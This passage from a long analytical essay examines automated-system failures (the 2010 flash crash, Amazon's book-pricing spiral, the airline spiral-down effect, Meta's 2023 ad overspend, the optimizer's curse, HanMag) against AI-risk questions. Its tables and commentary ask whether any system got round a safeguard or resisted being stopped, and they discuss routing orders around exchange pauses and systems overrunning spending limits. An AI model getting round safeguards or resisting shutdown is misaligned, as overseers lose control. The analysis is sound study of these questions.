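The researchers sorted these accounts by behaviour. An intermediary had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three earlier days, hold end-of-day positions that averaged no more than 5% of its trading volume, and stay close to its end-of-day position from minute to minute. They called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. Accounts that ended the day with a large net purchase or sale were "fundamental" buyers or sellers, most likely institutions investing for longer periods.

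The intermediaries' combined inventory did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the sell order was more than 12 times as large. In the minutes before the crash, fundamental sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. Kirilenko and colleagues found that most of this difference went to other traders, who could probably accept it because they were selling shares at the same time. High-frequency traders were therefore never going to hold the seller's contracts for long. Their inventories were limited on ordinary days too, but on those days other buyers soon bought the contracts from them.

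The study also tested whether high-frequency traders changed their behaviour during the crash. For each second, the researchers compared changes in traders' inventory with price changes in that second and the 20 before it. On the three calm days, high-frequency traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick, the smallest step, than when it did not move. Market makers instead bought as prices fell. While prices were falling in the crash, this relationship did not change significantly for high-frequency traders, but it did for market makers.

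In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. These traders often bought or sold the last few contracts available at a price just before it moved, ahead of slower traders. On a calm day, this makes prices change milliseconds sooner, but it can deepen the fall when one large seller is pushing prices down.

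The records cover only completed trades, so they can't be used to identify who cancelled offers to buy. They also exclude the stock market, where the most extreme prices occurred. Comparing inventories with prices does not establish which caused the other. The data are confidential, and the researchers thought others were unlikely ever to check their results. The regulators based part of the official account on the study's first draft, so the two are not fully independent.

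### Was the sell program to blame?

Waddell & Reed gave its trading records to Nanex, a market data firm. According to aiCIO, Nanex found that the program did most of its selling after prices had reached their lowest point, and that it stopped when prices fell sharply. Nanex instead blamed firms that had bought contracts from the program and then resold 2,000 or more at a time. Its founder, Eric Hunsader, told Euromoney that one trader had bought 3,000 contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, which used up all the offers to buy at the ten best prices.

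The two accounts of the timing are compatible. If the program had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45, it sold the other 40,000, or 53%, afterwards. But 35,000 was almost six times the largest inventory that the intermediaries held. Nanex's point about speed is stronger. If the program ran for 20 minutes in total, it sold about twice as fast after the pause as before it, and prices rose anyway. Fast selling was therefore not enough to cause a crash when buyers were present.

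Sources disagree about whether the program ignored prices. Flood's *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* says the algorithm belonged to Barclays Capital, the seller's broker. People close to the trade told Flood that it had handled much larger orders without similar trouble. A CFTC spokesman replied that investigators had interviewed both the seller and the broker and were confident of their description, but the agency would not say whether they had interviewed the engineers. The TRADE's *Mixed signals on 6 May* also reported disagreement over whether the order had a price limit. A limit would have been simple to add and might have stopped the program before the exchange had to intervene.

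Nanex also argued that the program never sent orders designed to trade immediately. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, finance researchers who obtained the seller's data, found that half of its orders were market orders, which are designed to trade immediately. This is evidence against the most favourable descriptions of the program, though it doesn't settle whether the program slowed down when prices fell.

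CME Group (2010) defended the seller by noting that its 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The second figure is weak evidence because the program was set to sell 9% of volume, so its share would have stayed near that level however fast it sold. In a May statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed had also defended its trade, arguing that the E-mini rallied during it. That is true of the period after the pause.

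Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, took a middle position. He wrote in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) that there was "no one culprit", and later told aiCIO that the order was the first domino to fall. This seems about right on the available evidence. The order was dangerous because the market was nervous and firms were quick to resell, and the volume target made it more dangerous.

### Broken links, order flow and a trader in London

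Other researchers put more weight on problems in the market around the order. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, a third paper with that title, presents "suggestive evidence" that arbitrage between markets broke down. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY until the prices match. A seller of E-minis therefore has access to buyers in both markets. Without arbitrage, the seller must find buyers in the E-mini market alone.

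In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge), Yueshen summarized their finding that prices for the same securities began to differ between exchanges shortly before the crash. The stocks affected first were also the first to crash. At the widest gap, traders could buy the E-mini for over 1% less than others were offering to pay for SPY. The researchers estimated that the large seller lost $98.6 million to $229.8 million by trading under these conditions, or about 2% to 6% of the order's value. On this view, the seller was a victim of the crash, although it may also have helped start it.

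Easley, Lopez and O'Hara found abnormally "toxic" order flow in the hours before the crash, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. Order flow is the balance between buying and selling. It is toxic when market makers are likely to lose money because they are probably trading with better-informed people, which gives them good reason to withdraw. If the finding is right, the market was fragile well before 2:32.

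In April 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader who worked from his parents' house in London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. Sarao's program had placed large E-mini sell orders at prices too high to attract buyers and kept moving them as the market moved. The CFTC argued that the resulting imbalance in the order book helped cause the crash.

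Aldrich and his co-authors tested this claim with the full order book, recorded to the millisecond. They confirmed that sell orders far from the current price had built up in the hour before the crash, as the charges implied. But on the days they sampled, such imbalances had little or no effect on later prices. They concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the regulators' original explanation fitted the data. They could not rule out that some trading programs reacted to his orders and drove other traders away, because nobody outside the firms knows what those programs were designed to do.

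The same data cast some doubt on another popular explanation, Hunsader's argument that the sudden sale of 3,000 contracts produced more data than the market's systems could process. Message traffic in the E-mini was high, but Aldrich and colleagues found comparable rates on 9 August 2011, the exchange's busiest day for messages, when no such crash occurred. Elsewhere, reports of SPY trades did arrive later and later as prices fell, so some traders may have been looking at out-of-date prices.

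### How five seconds helped

The safeguard that paused the E-mini is called Stop Logic. It checks whether a chain of automatic stop orders would move the price by more than a set limit, which for the E-mini was six index points, or a little over 0.5%. If so, the exchange stops completing trades for five seconds. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then restarts trading with an auction like the one that opens each day.

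Five seconds is far too short for anyone to work out what has gone wrong, but the pause could still help because it let offers to buy accumulate while none could be filled. According to the regulators, selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues argued in 2014 that exchanges should use short pauses more often, because an auction makes traders supply liquidity together instead of racing to trade ahead of each other.

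The timing suggests that the pause stopped the fall, but one event can't prove it. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that the delay in SPY trade reports reached 90 seconds shortly after the pause. Under the rules of the time, reports delayed that long were labelled as late, and the recovery began immediately after the labels appeared. Traders may have returned because they could finally tell which prices were old. The researchers called this explanation preliminary and said the labels might not have helped without the pause.

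Automated trading may also have contributed to the recovery. Ben van Vliet, a trading researcher who worked with the exchange and the CFTC, told aiCIO that prices rebounded so fast because programs calculated that securities were cheap and bought them.

### The five questions applied to the crash

The sell program set its speed by a fixed rule. It may have searched a little when choosing how to place individual orders, and some high-frequency trading firms' programs probably searched for profitable trades. But the account records show that these firms traded much as they had all week, with no sign of a new and extreme strategy. The crash is therefore little evidence for edge instantiation or nearest unblocked strategy.

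The sell program met its stated goal by selling every contract and keeping to its share of volume, but it probably cost its owner a great deal of money. This makes it a better example of a wrongly stated goal than anything at Knight or Everbright. An operations research analyst would recognize the error, and a limit on price or on contracts per minute would have been an ordinary correction.

The crash as a whole is harder to fit into the operations research cycle. A reviewer at a high-frequency firm would have seen a program keeping its inventory small, and a reviewer at a firm whose system had shut down would have seen a safety feature working. The harm came from the systems' combined behavior, which no single firm could inspect. That is a problem for a skeptic who relies on each operator to check its own system, though it isn't the problem Yudkowsky describes.

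When the New York Stock Exchange paused trading in a share, programs sent orders to other venues that still allowed selling. This was the closest any program came to getting round a safeguard, but people had built that routing deliberately, so the programs did not find the workaround themselves.

The problem was that too many programs stopped at once, not that any resisted being stopped. In most discussions of AI safety, shutting a system down is the safe option, but others depend on the service a market maker's program provides, so its sudden absence can also cause harm.

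An automatic pause seems to have ended the fall in the E-mini about four minutes after the steep part began. This supports the skeptic's claim that a crude limit can work without anyone understanding the fault. The pause did not protect individual shares, which had no coordinated pause across exchanges until regulators later introduced circuit breakers for them. For many of those shares, exchanges cancelled trades after the close, a remedy that requires the power to undo what the programs did.

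## Pricing spirals and runaway bidding

The sell program in the flash crash based its pace on trading volume, which its own sales added to. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon created a much simpler feedback loop, and an outsider could work out the arithmetic from the prices on a web page.

### The $23.7 million book

A researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted another copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones. According to Solon (2011), a seller called profnath was asking $1,730,045.91 for one of the new copies, and another called bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95 for the other.

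The next day, both prices were close to $2.8 million. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, described the pattern he found by reloading the page. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full cycle therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

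This is the loop's feedback factor. At one cycle a day, the price rose by almost 27% daily and doubled about every three days.

The rule fits the recorded prices closely. Two cycles raise the price from $2,198,177.95 to $3,536,675, within a dollar of the price at the end of Eisen's second day. Ten cycles multiply the starting price by about 10.78, to $23,698,697. The recorded peak, on 18 April, was $23,698,655.93, and rounding in the two factors can account for the $41 difference. CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) dated Eisen's observations from 8 to 18 April, which is also consistent with ten daily cycles.

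Nobody outside the two businesses knows when the spiral began. If the price started at about $135 and rose at the same rate throughout, the spiral had been running for about 41 days when Eisen's colleague found it.

### Growth, decay and price ceilings

If one seller always charges *a* times the other's price, and the other always charges *b* times the first's, a starting price *p* becomes (*ab*)ⁿ*p* after *n* cycles. The price grows without limit if *ab* is above 1, shrinks towards zero if it is below 1, and stays the same if it is exactly 1.

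Neither bookseller's rule looks dangerous alone. Against a rival with a fixed price, each would have changed its own price once and stopped. But profnath undercut bordeebook by only 0.17%, so any bordeebook markup above about 0.17% was enough to make both prices keep rising.

On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed. Bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. The reset lowered the prices but did not fix the loop. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book at $237.19 on 23 April, and CNN found it at $976.98 two days later. The price was rising faster than before, since six daily cycles at the old factor would have taken $134.97 only to about $562. The sellers may have changed their rules or begun repricing more often, but the factor was still above 1, because the price kept climbing.

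A price ceiling set by either seller would have ended the spiral. If profnath had capped its price at $1,000, bordeebook would have stopped at $1,270.59. Victor Rosenman, who ran a repricing company called Feedvisor, told CNN that sellers could easily set such ceilings and that leaving them out was "a very basic mistake".

A factor below 1 would also have stopped the rise, but it creates a downward spiral instead. If two sellers each undercut the other by 2%, a $50 book falls to a penny in about 211 cycles, or a couple of months at several cycles a day. The bookseller Dan Gregory thought this was the more common outcome. His *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (2011) described large sellers who let prices fall to a penny and made their money on shipping. A seller who wants to avoid penny prices needs a price floor.

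Eisen inferred both rules from posted prices, and neither Amazon nor the sellers answered CNN's questions. The prices fit the rules closely enough to make the rules fairly certain, but they reveal little about motives, because the two proposed explanations predict the same multiplier. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and planned to buy one from profnath if anyone ordered, so it needed a margin. Gregory suggested that some sellers overprice deliberately to make buyers think their copy is better.

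### How airlines taught their forecasts to fall

A feedback loop can also run through an optimizer. Airlines sell seats on the same flight at several fares, and their software sets a protection level, which is the number of seats held back for passengers who will pay the higher fares. A standard method, Littlewood's rule, compares a guaranteed sale at the low fare with a possible sale at the high fare. If the fares are $100 and $400, the airline should keep reserving seats as long as each extra one has more than a 25% chance of selling for $400.

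The airline uses past sales to estimate demand for full-fare tickets and decide how many seats to reserve for them. This method assumes that demand for expensive tickets doesn't depend on whether cheap ones are available, which is wrong if some passengers would pay $400 but take a $100 ticket when they see one. Selling more cheap seats then reduces full-fare sales, which the forecasting software records as weaker demand. The optimizer then reserves fewer full-fare seats on the next flight. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) gives the standard mathematical treatment.

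Eijken's student thesis, *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (2009), adapts their example to numbers readers can check by hand. A flight has 60 seats and always attracts 50 passengers, who would all pay $400 but buy at $100 if they can. The airline begins with the best possible policy, reserving every seat for the higher fare. After each flight, it applies Littlewood's rule to all the full-fare sales recorded so far.

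| Flights | Seats reserved | Sold at $400 | Sold at $100 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | $20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | $17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | $14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | $11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | $8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | $5,000 |

The first flight sells 50 full-fare tickets, so the airline reserves 50 seats on the second and offers the other ten cheaply, and ten passengers buy them. The next forecasts are based partly on flights with only 40 full-fare sales, and by the fifth flight the airline reserves only 40 seats. By the 257th, everyone pays $100 and revenue has fallen by 75%, although passengers are as willing to pay as at the start.

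The reservation can fall, stay the same or rise, depending on the numbers. In the same example with exactly 60 passengers, it would stay at 60. With more than 60 passengers, it would never fall low enough to release cheap seats, and if it started low, it would rise.

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004), an earlier summary of the mathematical work, gives a less extreme case, in which only a third of passengers would accept either fare. The best policy on this 100-seat flight is to reserve 95 seats. The airline's faulty model recommends 70, which is a tolerable mistake if the airline runs the model only once. But when the airline keeps updating the model with its own sales, the reservation falls to the worst possible level. More data makes the recommendation worse because the airline's earlier decisions helped produce that data.

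### How practitioners found and corrected it

Kleywegt and colleagues noted that some practitioners already knew of the problem and that another group had demonstrated it by simulation in 2001. The false assumption about passengers was also old. Airlines had once attached conditions to cheap tickets, such as a Saturday-night stay, that kept most business travellers from buying them. Low-cost airlines then dropped many of these conditions, and the older airlines followed. Fiig, Isler and colleagues wrote in *Optimization of mixed fare structures* that this made a "questionable yet tolerable" assumption almost completely invalid. Two of the paper's four authors worked for airlines.

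A spiral of this kind fills planes with low-fare passengers, so a manager who tracks empty seats sees an improvement while revenue falls. Belobaba's 2008 teaching slides, *Airline Revenue Management*, report simulated revenue losses of up to 45% when an airline removed its fare conditions and kept its old software.

Fiig and colleagues described two corrections. One is to forecast passengers who want a particular kind of ticket separately from those who will buy whatever is cheapest. The other is to have the optimizer subtract from each cheap fare the revenue lost when it displaces more expensive sales. In their example, opening a $400 fare below a $600 one raises ticket sales from about 77 to 104, but everyone pays $400, so revenue drops from $46,100 to $41,486. The airline loses about $172 for each additional passenger, and an optimizer that values the fare at −$172 keeps it closed.

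In their simulation of an airline with no competitors and no fare conditions, better forecasting raised revenue by about 16%. Adding the second correction brought the total gain to about 35%, even though the share of seats filled fell from 85% to 74%. With a competing airline, the total gain was about 20%. Competition made the original spiral worse, because passengers who could not get a cheap seat on one airline could often find one on the other.

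These gains come from simulated passengers, and Belobaba found that many airlines still had not installed the corrections by 2008. Some had lost faith in their software and gone back to simple rules and manual overrides. Eijken also tested an older correction, which reduced the spiral but did not eliminate it.

### How an advertising system spends a budget

Online platforms sell much of their advertising space through automatic auctions, one for each opportunity to show an ad. An advertiser on Facebook sets a goal and a budget, and Meta's software decides when to spend the money and which users to reach.

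Ad-bidding software has to estimate how much each viewer is worth. Suppose a shop will pay $20 for a sale. If the software estimates that a viewer has a 1% chance of buying, showing that person the ad is worth up to 20 cents. If it wrongly estimates 10%, it can bid up to $2, and the budget runs out much faster without producing more sales. The software also needs a way to pace its spending, so that it doesn't use up the day's budget early in the morning.

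Advertisers can set two main limits. A daily budget restricts total spending, although Meta allows itself to exceed it by 25%. A cost cap restricts what the advertiser pays for a result such as a sale. Many advertisers set the daily budget far above what they expect to spend, so that their ads can keep running on a very good day, and rely on the cost cap for protection.

### Meta's overspending in April 2023

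Early on Sunday, 23 April 2023, many advertisers' campaigns on Meta began spending far faster than usual. AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?* used advertisers' reports to place the problem between roughly 2 and 8 a.m. Eastern time. Meta's status notice, as quoted in Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023), gave a start time equivalent to 4 a.m. Eastern. While it worked on the problem, Meta stopped showing ads on its Audience Network, which places them in other companies' apps.

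The only technical explanation came from a Meta spokesperson quoted in Gizmodo's *Facebook's Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers*, who said the fault caused "some miscalibration" in campaigns that aimed for certain kinds of sales. This made the campaigns spend faster and at more variable cost, according to the spokesperson. Advertisers complained of spending at more than double their daily limits. Meta replied that it had no evidence of any account exceeding the 25% allowance.

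A case in AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* shows how little that allowance could protect people. A woman who sells handmade clothes normally spent $50 to $150 on ads on a Sunday, but had set a daily budget of $10,000 in case of an exceptional day. When her cost cap stopped working, Meta's system spent $12,500, exactly 125% of the budget and more than 80 times her usual amount. The system stayed within the outer limit, but she had relied on the cost cap to keep spending well below it. Citigroup's hard blocks also let through far more than anyone intended.

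An AdExchanger journalist, extrapolating from advertisers' accounts, estimated that the fault misspent tens, perhaps hundreds, of millions of dollars. Six agency executives expected refunds of half to two-thirds of the day's spending, but Meta rejected the clothes seller's first request. Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch* cited a Bloomberg report that refunds began on 12 May and varied for no clear reason.

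Smaller incidents followed. *Meta's 'set it and forget it' AI ad tools are misfiring* (The Verge, 2024) reported that on Valentine's Day 2024, one of Meta's automated ad tools spent about 75% of two clients' daily budgets within a couple of hours. Marketing Brew (2024) reported continuing complaints that September. It also quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling investors that advertisers would eventually need to supply only an objective and a budget. This evidence comes mostly from agencies and advertisers who were angry about losing money and includes none of Meta's internal records, so it establishes that the system overspent but not why.

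### Can automatic bidders destabilize one another?

Suppose a bidding program compares its spending with its plan every hour. If it has overspent, it cuts its bid by the same percentage, and if it has underspent, it raises its bid by the same percentage. If bidding 10% too high makes it overspend by 15%, it cuts its bid by 15%, which leaves the bid about 5% too low. The next correction leaves it about 2.5% too high, and the errors soon die out.

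Bidding errors can grow when a rival follows the same rule. When one program bids too low, the other wins more auctions. In this example, a rival's bid 10% below the right level adds another 10% to a program's spending, and one 10% above it has the opposite effect. If the first program starts by bidding 10% too high and the second 10% too low, the first overspends by 25% and the second underspends by 25%. After their corrections, the first bids 15% too low and the second 15% too high. An hour later, the first is 22.5% too high and the second 22.5% too low.

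The feedback factor here multiplies an error instead of a price. It is −0.5 for the program alone and −1.5 for the pair. Both values are negative, so the error changes direction each time. Errors shrink to zero only if the factor is between −1 and 1. Halving every correction would make the pair stable again, but a company that tested its program against rivals with fixed bids would have no reason to do this.

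Real auctions have thousands of bidders, and the assumed percentages are only illustrative. Little public evidence shows that such swings occur in live advertising markets, partly because the platforms hold the bidding records. Rijo (2026) reported in *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* that one British homeware retailer's cost per click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week. The advertising company smec linked the rise to rivals changing their bidding targets. But this is weak evidence because it covers only one retailer for one week, and the rise could be due to chance or the approach of Christmas.

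People are handing more of the work to automated systems. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI withdrew some of advertisers' bid controls in August 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Bid controls shrink as ad measurement breaks*). AI agents gained the ability to change live campaigns that same month, according to *The week AI agents got the ad account* (Rijo, 2026). Advertising agencies responded with audit logs and daily limits on tokens, the units of text that an AI model processes (Rijo, 2026, *AI agents now buy media, so agencies are metering them*). A token limit controls how much an agent computes but not how much it bids, so it cannot replace a spending cap.

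### What the five questions reveal about these loops

| Question | Amazon book | Airline seats | Meta, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search or fixed rule? | Fixed rules, inferred from prices | Search | Probably search, but the faulty part is unknown |
| Did the harmful action score well? | No sign of an objective | Yes, on a false forecast | Unknown |
| Did the system get round a fix? | No | No | No evidence |
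| Did it resist being stopped? | No | No | No |
| What stopped it? | A price reset, only briefly | Analysts, over several years | Meta's staff, within hours |

The book is the most famous of these cases and the least informative about optimizers. Two multiplications produced an absurd price, and there is no sign that anyone paid it. The case does show that correcting the output can leave the cause in place, but people made that mistake, and no program exploited it.

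The airline spiral is better evidence because an optimizer caused the harm while pursuing its stated objective, and the spiral ended at an extreme, with no seats reserved. It still differs from edge instantiation, in which the objective itself is the problem. Yudkowsky's cauldron machine floods the building because its objective is wrong, even if its beliefs are accurate. The airline's optimizer pursued revenue, which the airline did want, and reserving no seats scored best only after repeated use had made the forecast inaccurate.

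Specialists eventually identified the false assumption and changed the optimizer's inputs, and nothing suggests that the optimizer then lowered revenue in some other way. A skeptic can fairly call this repair a success for operations research. But the harm built up while analysts were supervising the system. Each day's reservation looked plausible and the planes were full, so someone who read every plan could have approved them all.

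Meta's case would matter more to the dispute if outsiders knew what "miscalibration" meant. If the software overestimated the chance of a sale, it was choosing bad purchases because they scored well. If the cost cap failed to load, the incident is more like the failure of Knight Capital's router. Advertisers could not investigate either possibility. In the first hours, on a Sunday morning when many of them were asleep, they could stop the spending only by noticing it and switching off their campaigns.

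## Automated systems that act on their own estimation errors

An ad-bidding program that overestimates the value of some viewers and underestimates the value of others will mostly buy ads shown to those it overestimates, because they look like bargains. This happens even if its estimates are right on average and, unlike the failure at Knight Capital, it can happen without faulty code. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

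### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a program must choose among n options. Option i has a true value μ(i), which the program doesn't know, and an estimate V(i). The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average μ(i) over many repetitions. The program picks the option with the highest estimate. Call its choice w, and call the truly best option b. Then:

V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(b) − μ(w) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

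The first step holds because w has the highest estimate, and the second because b has the highest true value. The last term, the error in the estimate of b, averages zero because b is defined by its true value, regardless of its estimate. The left side, the program's overestimate of its own choice, must therefore average zero or more, and it averages more than zero whenever the program has some chance of choosing wrongly. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives this proof alongside Smith and Winkler's examples.

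In the simplest example, every option has the same true value, and the errors are independent draws from the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The option that looks best is then the one with the most favorable error.

| Options compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

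Smith and Winkler gave the figures for up to ten options, and the other two come from Ben-Haim's formula for the largest of n draws. The overestimate keeps growing as the number of options increases, but more and more slowly.

The overestimate is largest when the options' true values are equal. When one option is clearly better than the rest, the program usually finds it, and luck matters less. The 2006 paper overstated how much this reduces the overestimate. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, it gave an average overestimate of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure to 0.54 after a consultant spotted a mistake in the simulation. The program picks the best option 73% of the time in that example, so even a fairly reliable choice can come with an inflated forecast.

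The effect is weaker when the estimates share an error. For example, two plans for developing the same oil field may depend on the same guess about how much oil it holds. If that guess is too high, both plans look too good, but choosing between them adds no further bias.

### Pulling estimates towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate before choosing, using what is known about options of that kind. Let m be the average true value of such options, τ the standard deviation of their true values, and σ the standard deviation of the errors. If both distributions are normal, the adjusted estimate is:

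m + k(V − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose a type of trade breaks even on average, with a standard deviation of $500 in true profits and $1,000 in estimation errors. Then k is 0.2, and a firm should expect $600 from a trade that appears to make $3,000.

The adjustment can also change which option ranks first. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50, and the other nine have labels that may be wrong by up to 19 coins. The highest label is 60, but all nine of those boxes contain 45 coins. Anyone who adjusted for the unreliable labels would be more likely to choose the box of 50.

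*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that the method removes the average disappointment and never makes choices worse on average. Both results depend on having the right distributions. If the firm wrongly believed that true profits had a standard deviation of $2,000, it would calculate k as 0.8 and expect $2,400 from the same trade. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to get these distributions from somewhere. A firm that has made thousands of similar trades can estimate them from its records, but a firm entering a new market has to guess.

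Another remedy is to choose with one set of data and judge the choice with a second, independent set, whose errors did not influence the choice. Hado van Hasselt used this idea to improve Q-learning, a method for learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An ordinary Q-learning program updates its estimates using the highest estimate for the next step, so its estimates are subject to the optimizer's curse. Van Hasselt's version keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the action and the other to value it.

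The bias also appears in routine business decisions. Online companies test changes on random samples of users and launch the ones that seem to work. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) say in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that these tests often exaggerate the benefit of the launched changes, and they propose a form of the same adjustment.

### Portfolios that magnify small errors

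Investors face a version of this problem when they use mean-variance optimization, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. The method chooses a mix of investments by weighing expected return against variance, a measure of risk. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the method's main fault is that it tends to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs. He wrote that without limits on the mix, it can do worse than splitting the money equally.

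An example with two similar funds shows why. Each has a true expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.95. An analyst estimates the returns at 9% and 7%, an error of one percentage point each way. The optimizer maximizes expected return minus 1.25 times the variance. Its best portfolio puts 250% of the investor's money into the first fund, financed by a 150% short position in the second. Because the funds move together, the short position cancels much of the risk, and the false gap in estimated returns appears to offer profit at little added risk. The portfolio's estimated return is 12%. The investor gets 8% on average, the same as from an equal split, and the standard deviation rises from about 20% to 23%.

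Now suppose the investor forbids short selling and allows no more than 60% in either fund. The optimizer puts 60% in one fund and 40% in the other and predicts an 8.2% return, with almost the same risk as an equal split. But the limit would restrict the investor just as much if the gap were real.

Experts disagree about how much the problem matters in practice. Kritzman called the claim of error maximization hype in a 2006 paper, on the basis of two example portfolios, and Michaud (2019) was still replying to him. The two-fund example suggests that they may disagree because picking the wrong fund loses almost nothing unless the optimizer can bet heavily on the difference. Mynbayeva, Lamb and Zhao (2021) found evidence that adjusting the estimates of how investments move together improves results. Many practitioners rely on limits instead. *Estimation Error and Portfolio Optimization*, from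 Michaud's own firm, describes optimizers as mainly a convenient framework for imposing ad hoc constraints, though the firm promotes a trademarked alternative. Much as Dantzig did with vinegar, an investment manager who sees a recommendation to hold 250% of one fund can add a limit and run the model again.

### What immediate execution changes

A trading program may act before anyone can review its estimates. Suppose every trade it considers would break even before costs, its profit estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $1,000, and each trade costs $2,000 to carry out. The program makes the trade with the highest estimated profit before costs whenever that estimate exceeds the cost. It trades on about 21% of occasions if it compares ten candidates at a time, and practically every time if it compares 1,000. It loses $2,000 on each trade. A reviewer who made a fresh, equally noisy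 estimate of each selected trade would approve only about 2% of them.

A second program with independent data would serve as well as a human reviewer. Two well-known business failures look at first like real examples of a system acting on its own inflated estimates.

### HanMag Securities, December 2013

HanMag Securities, a small South Korean brokerage, used licensed software to trade options on the KOSPI 200 share index. An option is a right to buy or sell something at a set price, and its value depends partly on interest rates and the time left before it expires. On 12 December 2013, before the market opened, an employee of the software vendor typed "remaining days/0" instead of "remaining days/365" into a setting for the interest calculation, according to the Supreme Court of Korea (2023).

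The program lost about 46.2 billion won in 143 seconds, according to BizHankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds*. Asia Business Daily's *Accidental Finger Slip Causes Hundreds of Trillions to Vanish* reported that it made about 37,900 trades before an employee stopped it by unplugging the computer. HanMag went bankrupt. The firm had a market value of only $20 million and lost more than $45 million, part of which other members of the exchange had to cover, according to *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error*.

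The same Asia Business Daily article claimed that the mistake allowed "profit realization in all situations", which suggests that the program classified losing trades as profitable. The court's ruling contains a different explanation, from HanMag's side of the case. The program normally calculated a "box", made up of the highest price at which it would buy and the lowest at which it would sell. Within the box, it compared recent trades with the best available quotes and sent an order if a trade looked profitable. The wrong input left the box without limits, so the program followed only recent prices and quotes. According to Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*, the program offered to sell one option at 0.51 points or buy it at 62.65 when its market price was between 32.5 and 34.55.

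If this explanation is right, HanMag resembles Knight Capital more than the optimizer's curse, because a single bad input disabled a safeguard on every trade, whereas the curse comes from choosing among many estimates that each have their own error. The ruling doesn't settle the technical question, because the judges had to decide only whether HanMag could cancel the trades. They ruled that it could not, because it had been grossly negligent in letting an unlicensed vendor enter the numbers and in failing to check its orders.

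Most of the money went to one trading firm, Cassia Capital of Singapore, which gained more than 36 billion won. HanMag's bankruptcy trustee argued that Cassia had placed about 100 orders at implausible prices to trap anyone who made a mistake. The court was not persuaded, because Cassia had placed many of its orders before the market opened and traded in the same way on the days before and after. Many of the disputed trades were also close to the options' expected value. Cassia could profit from a rival's error through its orders without anyone at the firm knowing about the error.

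Sang Uk Park, an executive at the Korea Exchange, said in PostTrade 360's *This Korean member default in 2013 is still a cautionary tale* (2025) that HanMag was one of the few members without an automated kill switch, and that its managers, short of capital, had encouraged traders to put profit ahead of risk policy. Within weeks, Korean regulators announced that they would block orders too far from the latest price, according to the FSC's *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions* (2014). Such a rule would probably have stopped the worst orders, whichever explanation of the fault is correct.

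### Zillow Offers and the people who raised its prices

Zillow, an American property website, publishes computer estimates of the value of more than 100 million homes. In 2018, it began buying houses to repair and resell through Zillow Offers. On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the recorded value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more in the previous quarter than it now expected to get back. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on houses it had yet to buy. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices.

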